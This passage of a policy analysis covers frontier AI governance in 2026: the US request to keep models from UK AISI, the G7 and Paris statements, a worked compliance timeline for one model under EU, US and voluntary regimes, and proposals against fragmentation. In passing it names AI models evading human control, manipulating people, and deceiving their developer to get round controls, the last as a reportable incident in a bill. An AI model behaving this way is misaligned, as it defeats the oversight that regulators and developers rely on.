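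No trusted partners scheme for allied countries had become public by early December 2026. On 17 June techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders were still discussing one. According to Bitter, Macron expected progress on wider access within weeks, and reports in July described an American-led coalition built around such a programme. By then Commerce had lifted the ban, so allies no longer faced a general restriction from which they needed an exemption. This probably made the scheme less urgent for both sides.

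Allied access to the most capable models remained unresolved. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it again offered the model only to some American organisations and again said it was coordinating with the government to include others. Axios had concluded at the start of July that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases. Even the British government's testers were not treated as trusted partners for Mythos.

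### The request to keep models from British testers

UK AISI had been testing unreleased American models since 2024, and it helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before that model's release. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The two governments had agreed a year earlier to strengthen their institutes' partnership. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) states that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

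The administration said it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. A senior official also told Politico that the United States should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument is reasonable. As with early access under the June order, officials would want to repair weak points in government networks before more people could use the model to look for them. The argument is weaker when applied to UK AISI than to most other users, because it is a close ally's security institute with two years' experience of handling unreleased models. American agencies could also have tested the model at the same time as the British, as the two countries' institutes did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The point about American companies concerns precedence rather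 than security, and would apply equally to a model with no dangerous abilities.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. The institute therefore could not check for itself how well the model could attack software or how well its safeguards worked, while some American organisations were already using it. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it also held a model back.

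UK AISI had no legal remedy because developers give it access voluntarily. Bloomberg called it the world's best-funded government AI body of its kind, but its funding and expertise do not give it the power to compel access. The American request was not a legal order either, but Commerce had told Anthropic in June that it might bring back export controls. The company therefore had a strong reason to comply, while denying access to UK AISI risked only the British government's goodwill.

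The European Union has more formal power. Under Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and appoint independent experts to help. RUSI's analysis contrasts this published legal basis with the classified threshold in the American order. It also reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. UK AISI may have seen so many models early partly because it could not penalise developers for what it found.

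Legal powers might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. A British or European law could make testing a condition of selling a model in that market, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. Such a law would be more useful for a model like Fable 5, which its developer wants to sell everywhere. Even then, a company could face a foreign law that required access and an American export control that forbade it.

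The White House apparently reversed its position within three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without falling out with the administration. Reuters, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), interpreted the change as a softer position on international safety work. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to its request for comment. Reuters noted that Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, another sign that his position on safety requirements was changing.

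The reported reversal removes an obstacle, but UK AISI still has no right to access a model. It needs a willing developer and an American government that does not object. The White House could make the same request about the next model, since a newspaper report does not bind it.

### The chair's statement of 20 October

Nine days after the Telegraph's report, the G7's digital and technology ministers met online to follow up the Evian summit. The United States took part. France, as chair, issued a statement on the security of frontier AI models. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 described the statement using a provisional translation by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

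The ministers discussed two groups of risks:

- cybersecurity problems, and unintended behaviour by models that could lead to a loss of human control;
- deliberate misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

Eight months after Kratsios complained in New Delhi about "speculative risks", an American representative took part in a meeting whose published chair's statement names loss of control. This does not prove that the US government has accepted the concern, because a chair's statement usually records the chair's account of a discussion and carries less weight than a declaration every member has adopted.

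The ministers also discussed how developers could find and reduce risks at every stage, including before they put a model on the market. They saw a need for G7 members to converge on how they identify risks and incidents and share information about them. The September dispute was about a similar problem, since one member had tried to keep another from seeing a model first-hand. But a government could share information about a model's risks while refusing to share the model itself.

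Instead of creating a new institution, the statement favours using work that is already under way, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. It lists:

- the International Network of government testing bodies;
- standards bodies, in particular ISO and IEC, and the European organisations ETSI and CEN-CENELEC;
- the OECD's working party on AI governance;
- the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code.

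This is a sensible division of labour for measuring risks, and it spares the G7 a long negotiation over who would run a new body. It also suits Japan, as 春夏冬 pointed out, because Japan can bring a process it already leads. At the meeting the Japanese minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to cooperate with the OECD and other G7 members on risk assessment and information sharing, and he wanted to use the Friends Group to spread the G7's values. However, none of the listed bodies can force a developer to hand over a model or the Commerce Department to lift an export control.

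The most concrete new idea was a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's work, including when something serious happens quickly. The G7 currently has four separate channels that deal with parts of the problem:

| Existing channel | Who takes part or where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Digital and technology working group | Not specified in the statement |
| Cybersecurity working group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres |
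| Cyber expert group | Cyber experts from financial authorities, including finance ministries and central banks |
| Ise-Shima cyber group | The foreign affairs track |

A case like the June directive would concern all four. Banks lost a tool for finding flaws, cybersecurity agencies had to judge the danger, digital ministries had to deal with the developer, and diplomats with Washington. A single group of senior officials could at least have told allies quickly what the American concern was. Including export control officials would have made the group even more useful, since their department imposed the ban, but descriptions of the existing channels do not mention them.

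The ministers considered the group as one option among several but did not create it. The United States will hold the G7 presidency in 2027, so the Trump administration will have much of the say over whether the idea goes further.

### The Paris Call of November

France and Canada issued a joint declaration on frontier AI on 9 November, after talks in Paris. The Élysée published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Prime Minister of Canada published it as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration repeats the October statement's description of the risks and opportunities as "inherently global". It cites the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the AI meeting at Evian and a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September as groundwork for practical cooperation.

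The participants said they agreed on the need for predictable regulation, quick results on transparency and incident reporting, and rigorous evaluation. The first of their three commitments is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. The framework would build on existing ones and extend to researchers and developers as well as policymakers.

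A common testing method would make one government's results more useful to another. This would help an ally without access somewhat, if the government with access were willing to share its findings, but the ally would still need the model to check them.

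## One model release under several sets of expectations

The common evaluation framework promised in the Paris Call is still a plan, so a developer has to deal with each government and each voluntary promise separately. Suppose an American company is about to train a closed model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model learns from. It wants to sell the model in the United States, Britain and the European Union. It has signed the Seoul commitments, reports against the Hiroshima code and lets CAISI test its models. It has also signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), a voluntary document that sets out one way to meet the duties in the EU's AI Act, which is the only one of these instruments that is binding law.

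### What the compute figure decides

Developers often estimate the arithmetic needed for training as 6 × parameters × tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For this model:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The result is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but a little over a third of the 10^26 in Biden's revoked order, so the company would not have had to report this model to the Commerce Department even in 2024. A model with the same number of parameters would have needed almost 42 trillion training tokens to reach the US threshold.

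The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate should count only those. If this model used 100 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, the total would be 9 × 10^24, just under the EU line.

EU law presumes that a model above that line is as capable as the most advanced ones and therefore carries "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This means roughly that harm from its advanced capabilities could spread widely through the EU market. The company can argue that its model is less capable than presumed. If it loses, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so it would be risky to delay meeting them in the hope of winning.

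The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter also had doubts about the threshold. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the rules for about 5–15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and suggested that the Commission raise it or add capability tests.

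The American test for a covered frontier model already uses capability, but its benchmarking process is classified, so outsiders cannot determine whether the model is covered. The company could run public hacking tests, but it would not know which score corresponds to the government's threshold. The model's training compute of 3.6 × 10^25 operations doesn't settle the question either, because two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in hacking ability, depending on their data, later training and the tools they can use.

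Seeing the unpublished August framework may not help much. According to a source in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the government's position is essentially that companies know when they are making a frontier model. But the order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so this company may eventually get an answer by asking.

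### January and February: telling Brussels

Suppose the company settles the model's design on 4 January 2027. It then knows that the model will exceed 10^25 operations, although training will not pass that point until about 4.2 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, so the notification is due by 18 January.

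The EU Code then gives the company four weeks, until 15 February, to approve a safety framework. The company must send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must set measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin for errors in testing. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached.

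The company already has a public framework under the Seoul commitments and could reuse much of it for the AI Office. It chooses its own thresholds in both cases. The AI Office can read the reasoning behind those thresholds and ask for more, but nobody supervises the Seoul commitments.

The company does not have to notify any American agency at this stage. It may ask whether the model is likely to count as covered, but officials have reportedly encouraged developers to wait until a model is nearly ready.

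### April and May: who tests the model

The company plans to release the model to trusted partners on 1 May and to everyone else on 1 June. If officials decide the model is covered, the company can offer the US government access from 1 April, the full 30 days before the partners get it.

The model may fall outside the American framework, since Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems probably would. A model of this size could therefore face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models while the NSA has no interest in reviewing it.

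CAISI could test the model either way, because its agreements with developers are separate from the June order. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, mentioned a proposal for developers to give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. It noted that this would need no new legislation. If the model is covered, the company may have to answer similar cyber questions from both CAISI and the officials running the 30-day review.

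UK AISI can test the model if the company agrees. After the dispute of September 2026, the company would probably also check that the White House did not object.

The EU Code also requires independent evaluators to examine the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. If the American review kept the evaluators out during April, they could start on Monday 3 May and finish on Friday 28 May, four days before the public release. That would leave the company almost no time to act on their findings, so it would do better to bring them in before the American review or delay the launch.

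A European trusted partner would create another timing problem. The EU's main deadline falls when a company first makes a model available on the EU market. Giving the model to a bank in Frankfurt on 1 May would probably count as making it available, which would bring the deadline forward by a month. That gives the company a reason to choose only American partners.

### 1 June: what the public and regulators receive

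By release day, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report for this model. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to release the model. It must also include all the test results needed to understand those risks, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the main justification on 1 June and the rest by 22 June, 15 business days later.

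The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The company must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The EU Code also calls for public summaries of the safety framework and the Model Report, but only as far as these help to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders can see that this model is on it, but they have no comparable way to find out whether the US government designated the model as covered.

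Under the Hiroshima code, the company should publish a report on the model's capabilities and limits when it releases the model. A good system card would serve as this report and could also supply much of the EU summary. The OECD's reporting form has a different schedule. If the company last completed it in October 2026, its next report is due four months after this release. That report might not mention the model, because the form covers the whole organisation.

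### July: an incident

Suppose that on 10 July the company learns that attackers used its model in a serious breach of a German electricity company's network. Under the EU Code, it has until 15 July to send the AI Office an initial report. If the attack also caused a serious and irreversible disruption to the power supply, the deadline is 12 July. The Code allows ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The company must update its report every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

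The American framework has no public standard for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Some states have incident-reporting laws, but Axios found that they did not cover a recent case involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Hiroshima code calls for the company to share relevant information about incidents but sets no deadline. The American government could therefore learn about the German breach later than the AI Office, even though the developer is American.

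### The EU rules in force in December 2026

The duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but a model released in 2027 gets no extension.

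In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment moved the deadlines for many "high-risk" AI systems to 2027 and 2028. Those deadlines apply to particular uses of AI, and the AI Office still began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models in August.

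According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counted more than 30 recipients but dated the requests to 1 September. The requests show that supervision has begun, but they fall far short of a fine.

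The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The percentage applies above €500 million in turnover, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

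The table sets out the position for the closed model.

| Track | Trigger | Duty | Recipient | Publicity | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | NSA director finds cyber capability above a classified threshold | Give access for up to 30 days; help select trusted partners | Officials from several US agencies | None required; framework and threshold unpublished | No formal penalty |
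| CAISI testing | Agreement with the company | Give access before and after release | CAISI | CAISI decides what to publish | None |
| UK AISI testing | Company's consent, and in practice no US objection | Give access | UK AISI | Varies; some joint results published in 2024 | None |
| Seoul commitments | Company signed; its own risk thresholds apply | Publish a safety framework; do not develop or deploy if risks stay above the thresholds | The public | Framework public | Loss of reputation |
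| Hiroshima code and reporting framework | Company chooses to take part | Report on each significant release; complete the form yearly | The public, through the company and the OECD | Both reports public | Possible removal from the OECD's list |
| EU AI Act and EU Code | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Notify, test, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | AI Office | Summaries and list of models public; full reports confidential | Fines; restriction, withdrawal or recall |

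The American row understates the pressure on the company. A source told Axios that Trump's AI framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

### If the company publishes the weights

If the company instead lets anyone download the weights on 1 June, several answers change, even though the computing figure stays the same.

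The US framework excludes open models, so the company does not have to go through a 30-day review or joint selection of trusted partners. The executive order, as published in the Federal Register, does not distinguish between open and closed models. Officials could therefore remove the exemption by revising the unpublished framework, without a new order from the president.

CAISI and UK AISI still need the company's help to test the model before release. After release, they and the institutes in Tokyo and Nairobi can download it, and the White House can no longer keep it from British testers. The drawback is that attackers can download it at the same time.

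The company's promise under the Seoul commitments stays the same, but it needs to be surer of its decision because it cannot withdraw the model if it later turns out to exceed a threshold.

Under the Hiroshima code, the company is still expected to publish the same kinds of reports. It would have to change its account of how it monitors misuse, because it cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers.

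**EU rules.** Nearly all the duties still apply when the company publishes the model's weights. Developers of open models can usually skip the technical file for regulators, the documents for companies building on the model, and the appointment of an EU representative, but these exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk. The main change is that the EU Code no longer requires the company to protect the weights from theft once it has published them.

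Publishing the weights also makes it harder to avoid the AI Act. With a closed model, the company could choose not to serve European customers and would then have no obligations under the Act for that model. The Commission counts a download as a way of placing a model on the EU market, and a company that publishes weights online has little control over where people download them.

Under Commission guidelines, someone who modifies the model generally takes on a developer's responsibility for it only if they use more than a third of the original computing power. A third of 3.6 × 10^25 is 1.2 × 10^25, which is more than the EU threshold for a new model. A small group could remove the safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computing power and have none of these duties.

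### Conflicts, duplicated work and gaps

Because only the EU's rules are binding, most of these differences do not force the company to break one set of rules to obey another. The closest thing to a conflict is over disclosure. The company must send the AI Office its Model Report without redactions unless "national security laws" require them. American law on classified information would presumably qualify, so the company could leave out its score on the classified benchmark. A promise of secrecy under the voluntary framework probably would not qualify, because the company chose to make it.

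Government access to the model could cause a more serious conflict. Conner listed as an open question whether the American framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, and the AI Office demands to evaluate the model, the company would have to break either its promise to the US government or its legal duty in the EU. The EU has the stronger legal claim, but the company might find it easier to postpone the European launch, since the AI Office would have much less power over a model that isn't sold there. If the US banned export of the model, the company would have conflicting legal duties.

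Testing accounts for most of the duplicated work. The NSA, CAISI, UK AISI and the EU Code's independent evaluators may all want to know how well the model attacks software. Some repetition is valuable, as the joint tests of OpenAI's o1 showed. The EU Code might also allow some sharing of test results. It defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the company and is free from its control, which seems to allow a government institute with the right expertise. If UK AISI agreed to share its report, the company could use it to support its case to the AI Office, which would still make its own judgement.

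The company also has to describe the same risk management under the Seoul commitments, to the OECD and to the AI Office. This is tedious but not especially hard for a large developer, which can reuse most of the text.

The gaps are more worrying because a willing company couldn't close them with extra paperwork. The American framework bases its threshold on cyber capability, so a model that was good at manipulating people or evading human control might never reach it. The EU Code requires developers to assess both of those risks, along with cyberattacks and weapons. But a smaller model that hacks unusually well could fall below the EU's training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and those requirements would then apply only if the Commission noticed the model and designated it.

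Governments outside the United States and the EU have the least information. Canada and Japan belong to the G7, but neither gets the Model Report or the NSA's assessment under these arrangements. They would have to rely on the company's public documents or ask another government to share what it knows. The AI Office may consider results from the International Network, to which both countries belong, when it tells developers which risks to examine. The EU Code has no provision for sending the company's own results to the Network.

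## Whether fragmentation does harm, and proposals to reduce it

The company with the 400-billion-parameter model had to deal with six sets of expectations, which differed in what triggered them, what they required and who received the results. This is an example of fragmentation, in which several bodies govern the same activity with different definitions, triggers, duties or members. Political scientists call such a group of bodies a "regime complex", a term that Raustiala and Victor introduced in 2004 for overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a 2025 study of more than a hundred AI governance institutions found that they were concentrated in Europe and that their functions differed little. There is disagreement about whether this overlap does any harm.

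### The case that fragmentation is harmful

The most common complaint is about cost. A developer that answers to several authorities repeats tests and paperwork, and may have less money and staff left for making its models safe. Kirton argues that large technology firms need a coordinated G7 approach to avoid meeting eight different sets of national regulations. The duplication is real, as the imaginary release showed, but the size of the cost is mostly assumed. The work would be harder for smaller developers than for large ones, which can reuse much of their text. However, the drafters of the EU Code's safety chapter had only about 5–15 companies in mind.

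A second worry is that companies will choose the most lenient forum. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposal for managing the identities of AI systems, attributes "regulatory arbitrage" to a lack of international coordination. For frontier developers, this is largely an assumption. A company has little reason to move to escape the Hiroshima code when it can ignore it, as Meta and xAI have done with the reporting framework. Moving would not help much with the EU's AI Act either, because the Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. There is better evidence that governments choose forums that suit them. The Trump administration rejected the UN's dialogue on AI while recruiting members for Pax Silica, an alliance it leads.

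Gaps in coverage are easier to demonstrate, since some dangerous models could fall below the EU's computing threshold and others below the American cyber threshold. However, each gap comes from one authority's choice of threshold, not from fragmentation. A single world authority that used only one of these thresholds would miss the same models everywhere. Using both covers more dangerous models than using either alone, though each government may not know which models the other has identified.

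The best-supported premise is that test results from different countries cannot be compared. The institutes measured this problem themselves in the Llama 3.1 pilot and the later tests of agents, and the pilot also showed that cooperation can remove part of it.

Finally, fragmentation might slow the response to a crisis. In June 2026 allied governments had to lobby the Commerce Secretary over dinner while their banks and companies waited for access to Fable 5, and four G7 channels each arguably covered part of the problem. It is harder to show that a unified body would have done better, because one department of one government had imposed the ban and could have done so even if the G7 had had a single AI office. Better coordination might have brought the allies an explanation sooner. A serious incident that began in several countries at once would better test whether fragmentation slows the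 response, but no such incident has been well documented.

### The case for several overlapping bodies

The classic defence of regime complexes comes from climate policy. Keohane and Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that a loosely connected set of institutions can have advantages over any comprehensive regime that governments would realistically accept. It can adapt over time, and governments with different interests and abilities can take on different commitments. The argument depends on the comparison with a realistic alternative. An ideal global AI agency would be better than the present arrangements, but the United States has said it totally rejects global governance of AI, so a realistic agency would either be weak or exclude the United States, where most leading developers are based.

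Keohane and Victor defended regime complexes only under certain conditions, and they doubted that the climate institutions would cut emissions fast enough. A regime complex can therefore fail even when it is the best arrangement available.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of water and fisheries to reach a similar view. Ostrom found that governments, private groups and civil society could manage shared resources through many centres of decision-making rather than a single authority. The paper concludes that networked governance probably suits AI better than a hierarchy because the technology and the rules are changing so fast. The analogy is limited because fishers who share a lake can often see whether a neighbour is overfishing, while a government may know almost nothing about a foreign company's unreleased model.

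Resilience is the strongest argument for overlapping bodies, and the events of 2025 support it. After Trump revoked Biden's order, the OECD still opened its reporting framework, and the International Network continued under British coordination. If all of this work had depended on a single American-led agency, one president could have stopped it. But the work that survived was mostly voluntary, and it survived partly because participants had to do so little. The mandatory reports to the Commerce Department, which no other body required, ended with the order.

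The argument that fragmentation allows useful experiment is weaker so far. Governments have tried computing thresholds, capability thresholds, public questionnaires and joint tests, and they have borrowed from one another. For example, the second version of the OECD questionnaire includes promises from Seoul and New Delhi. But governments can learn from these experiments only if someone can compare the results. Nobody outside the American process can compare its classified benchmark with the EU's tests, so the people running one system might learn nothing from a failure in the other.

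The evidence on speed is also mixed. Early doubts about the EU's 10^25 threshold show how quickly a fixed rule can become outdated, and officials designed the American framework in 60 days. But the G7, which is flexible and has no treaty to amend, was only starting to discuss comparable risk assessments three years after it began the Hiroshima process.

### Would one central body be better?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, examined the history of other international regimes. They found that efficiency and political power favour a central institution, but that it could be slow and brittle, and that it is difficult to get many countries to join while keeping the rules strict. They thought a well-designed body could help if it covered a coherent set of issues, but that "locking-in an inadequate structure may pose a fate worse than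 fragmentation".

They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, and recommended watching whether the separate bodies were organising themselves or inadequate. Six years later there is evidence of both. The bodies increasingly reuse each other's documents, and the International Network has agreed how evaluators should report their methods. But no government has agreed to accept another's test of a frontier model in place of its own.

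*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) suggests why progress might be so uneven. It separates commercial AI, where overlapping standards bodies, regulators and companies gradually refine the rules, from strategic AI, where states compete over things like advanced chips. It argues that fragmentation in the strategic domain is not a coordination failure that better institutions could fix. The events of 2026 fit this distinction fairly well, because the United States and its allies kept working on measurement while arguing about access. But the distinction has limits, since Fable 5 was an ordinary commercial product on 11 June and a controlled export the next day.

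### When agreement is the mistake

Agreement can be worse than fragmentation if governments settle on weak rules, but most proposals to reduce fragmentation assume that more agreement is better. The New Delhi Declaration had wide support but no concrete commitments. If 89 countries adopted a single safety framework that also lacked concrete commitments, companies could say they met the international standard while doing very little.

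Common rules can also serve one country's interests. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* observes that countries skilled at promoting mutual recognition could gain disproportionate influence, which it calls a form of soft power. The Commerce Department has told CAISI to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards, so an ally has good reason to ask who benefits before it adopts an American test. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that a complicated common standard might also protect the largest developers, because they can afford safety testing and audits more easily than smaller competitors can.

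A technical version of the objection is that if every institute used the same flawed test, they would all miss the same danger. The joint tests of OpenAI's o1 revealed more because the two institutes used different hacking challenges. It is therefore safer for institutes to agree on how to report a test than to agree to run only one.

### Countries outside the G7, the UN and China

For many governments, exclusion is a bigger problem than duplication. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body counted 118 countries that took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and seven that took part in all of them. The New Delhi summit has since brought in many more governments, but signing a declaration gives a country no say in how CAISI or the EU's AI Office tests models its citizens will use. Organisations in some of the countries that back the Hiroshima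 process cannot submit a report.

The UN is the obvious forum for including every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet to discuss policy. Neither can make binding rules. The panel is another body whose work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report. But a government that distrusts a report commissioned by Britain may accept similar findings from a panel that the General Assembly set up, in which case some of the duplication is worthwhile.

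China takes part in many of these forums and is building its own. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* analyses the plan using Morse and Keohane's idea of "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states set up new institutions to contest the rules of existing ones. Each Western arrangement that excludes China strengthens China's case for an alternative, particularly among the other countries it excludes.

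### Accepting each other's tests

Under mutual recognition, a developer could test a model for hacking ability once, in London or Washington, and use the result in both. Rasser, an executive at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, makes the most detailed case for this in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). He thinks allies have practical reasons to join, because most of the frontier models they use are American and most of their own institutes lack the access, computing power and security-cleared staff to review them.

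He would start with the ten members of the International Network and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Governments would first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common test standards, and align their export controls much later. The first two steps seem to be in the wrong order, because a government cannot know what a foreign score means until the two countries' institutes agree on prompts and scoring.

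The institutes could begin with a modest version under their existing agreements, accepting one another's raw results as evidence while still making their own judgements. Anything stronger would be harder because no US federal law requires a safety review of a frontier model, so a British test would have no legal requirement to satisfy. The classified benchmark is another obstacle, because the NSA cannot easily rely on a foreign result without revealing what it was looking for.

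CAISI would also need more money. Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year. Allies' trust may be harder to secure than funding. Rasser admits that allies are "routing around" the United States because its export decisions have become unpredictable. The Commerce Department cut off British users of Fable 5 even though UK AISI had helped test its safeguards before release.

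### Shared thresholds and incident reports

A common threshold would let a company know early which of its models counted as advanced everywhere. Computing power is the obvious candidate because it is easy to calculate. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of three AI safety bills discussed below, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and counts both the original training and later fine-tuning. It lets officials raise the figure but not lower it. If the bill passed in that form, the easiest way to agree would be for the European Commission to raise its threshold, which the experts who led the safety chapter have suggested anyway. The rules would then converge, but there would be less oversight, because neither side's rules would cover the imaginary model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

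Incidents raise a similar problem. Under the July text, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- someone loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

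A "catastrophic risk" has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. If attackers used a model to breach a German electricity network without causing damage on that scale, the breach would trigger a report to Brussels but probably not to Washington. If a model deceived its developer and nobody was hurt, the incident could trigger a report to Washington but not to Brussels, because the EU Code's deadlines are mainly for breaches and actual harm.

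The OECD proposed a common reporting format for AI incidents in February 2025, and the International Network or the G7 could adopt one without legislation. Each country would still decide which incidents to collect, but all would record the date, the model and the harm in the same way. This would make it much easier to see when incidents in different countries involved the same flaw.

Precise definitions will take longer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to the American experience with cyberattacks. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, even within one legal system. Secrecy is another obstacle because an intelligence agency may learn of an incident that it does not want to describe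 to nine other governments.

### A coalition led by the United States

At the closed lunch on the last day of the Evian summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the leaders to form a US-led coalition on AI. A source told CNBC that he wanted its members to exclude China and to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components, intelligence, and countering cyberattacks and bioterrorism. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) compared the idea to "a kind of NATO for AI".

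Press reports attributed the proposal jointly to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Sam Altman seems to have described something different. According to OpenAI, he asked for an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing, analyze capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate. Such a forum would need wide membership to set global standards, whereas a coalition that controls access to chips and models has to restrict who joins.

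OpenAI wants the United States at the centre. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the American government can offer classified intelligence, secure computing and weapons expertise that no private company has. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the company hopes that a national standard will become the basis for a global approach built on democratic values. Both arguments are reasonable, and both suit a company that would prefer one set of rules, written in the country where it has the most influence. Amodei had a more immediate interest, because his company's best models were still offline.

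A coalition could do some things that the G7 cannot. If its members agreed in advance who would have access to which models, and what would happen in an emergency, a Canadian bank would not have to wait for talks at a dinner to settle its access. The US president could set up the coalition without Senate approval. Mark Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead on standards, although he had told Canadians that same week to diversify.

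The weakness is that the member with the models could still withdraw them, and a president could leave the coalition as easily as join it. The allies would also have to accept unequal treatment. Al Majalla described the related trusted partners scheme as a sign that the West was splitting into tiers under American technology, with some allies getting broad access and others less.

Leaving China out of a coalition makes agreement quicker and helps keep advanced chips from a rival. It also limits what the coalition could achieve, because the best open models come from Chinese developers. The office of Rep. Whitesides reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. A coalition without China could prepare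 the technical tools for verifying a slowdown, but it could not agree to a slowdown on the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have set.

### Fixing American policy in statute

Much of the uncertainty abroad comes from how easily American policy changes. A statute would last beyond one president, give foreign governments a published rule to plan around, and let companies challenge decisions in court. Rasser proposes an independent agency with a 30-day review before release and a 72-hour emergency review. Its remedies would escalate from a software patch and monitoring to temporary restrictions. In June, such an agency could have ordered Anthropic to fix the reported weakness while the models stayed online.

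*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI that were before Congress or in public draft in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
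| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (revised version) | Adam Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
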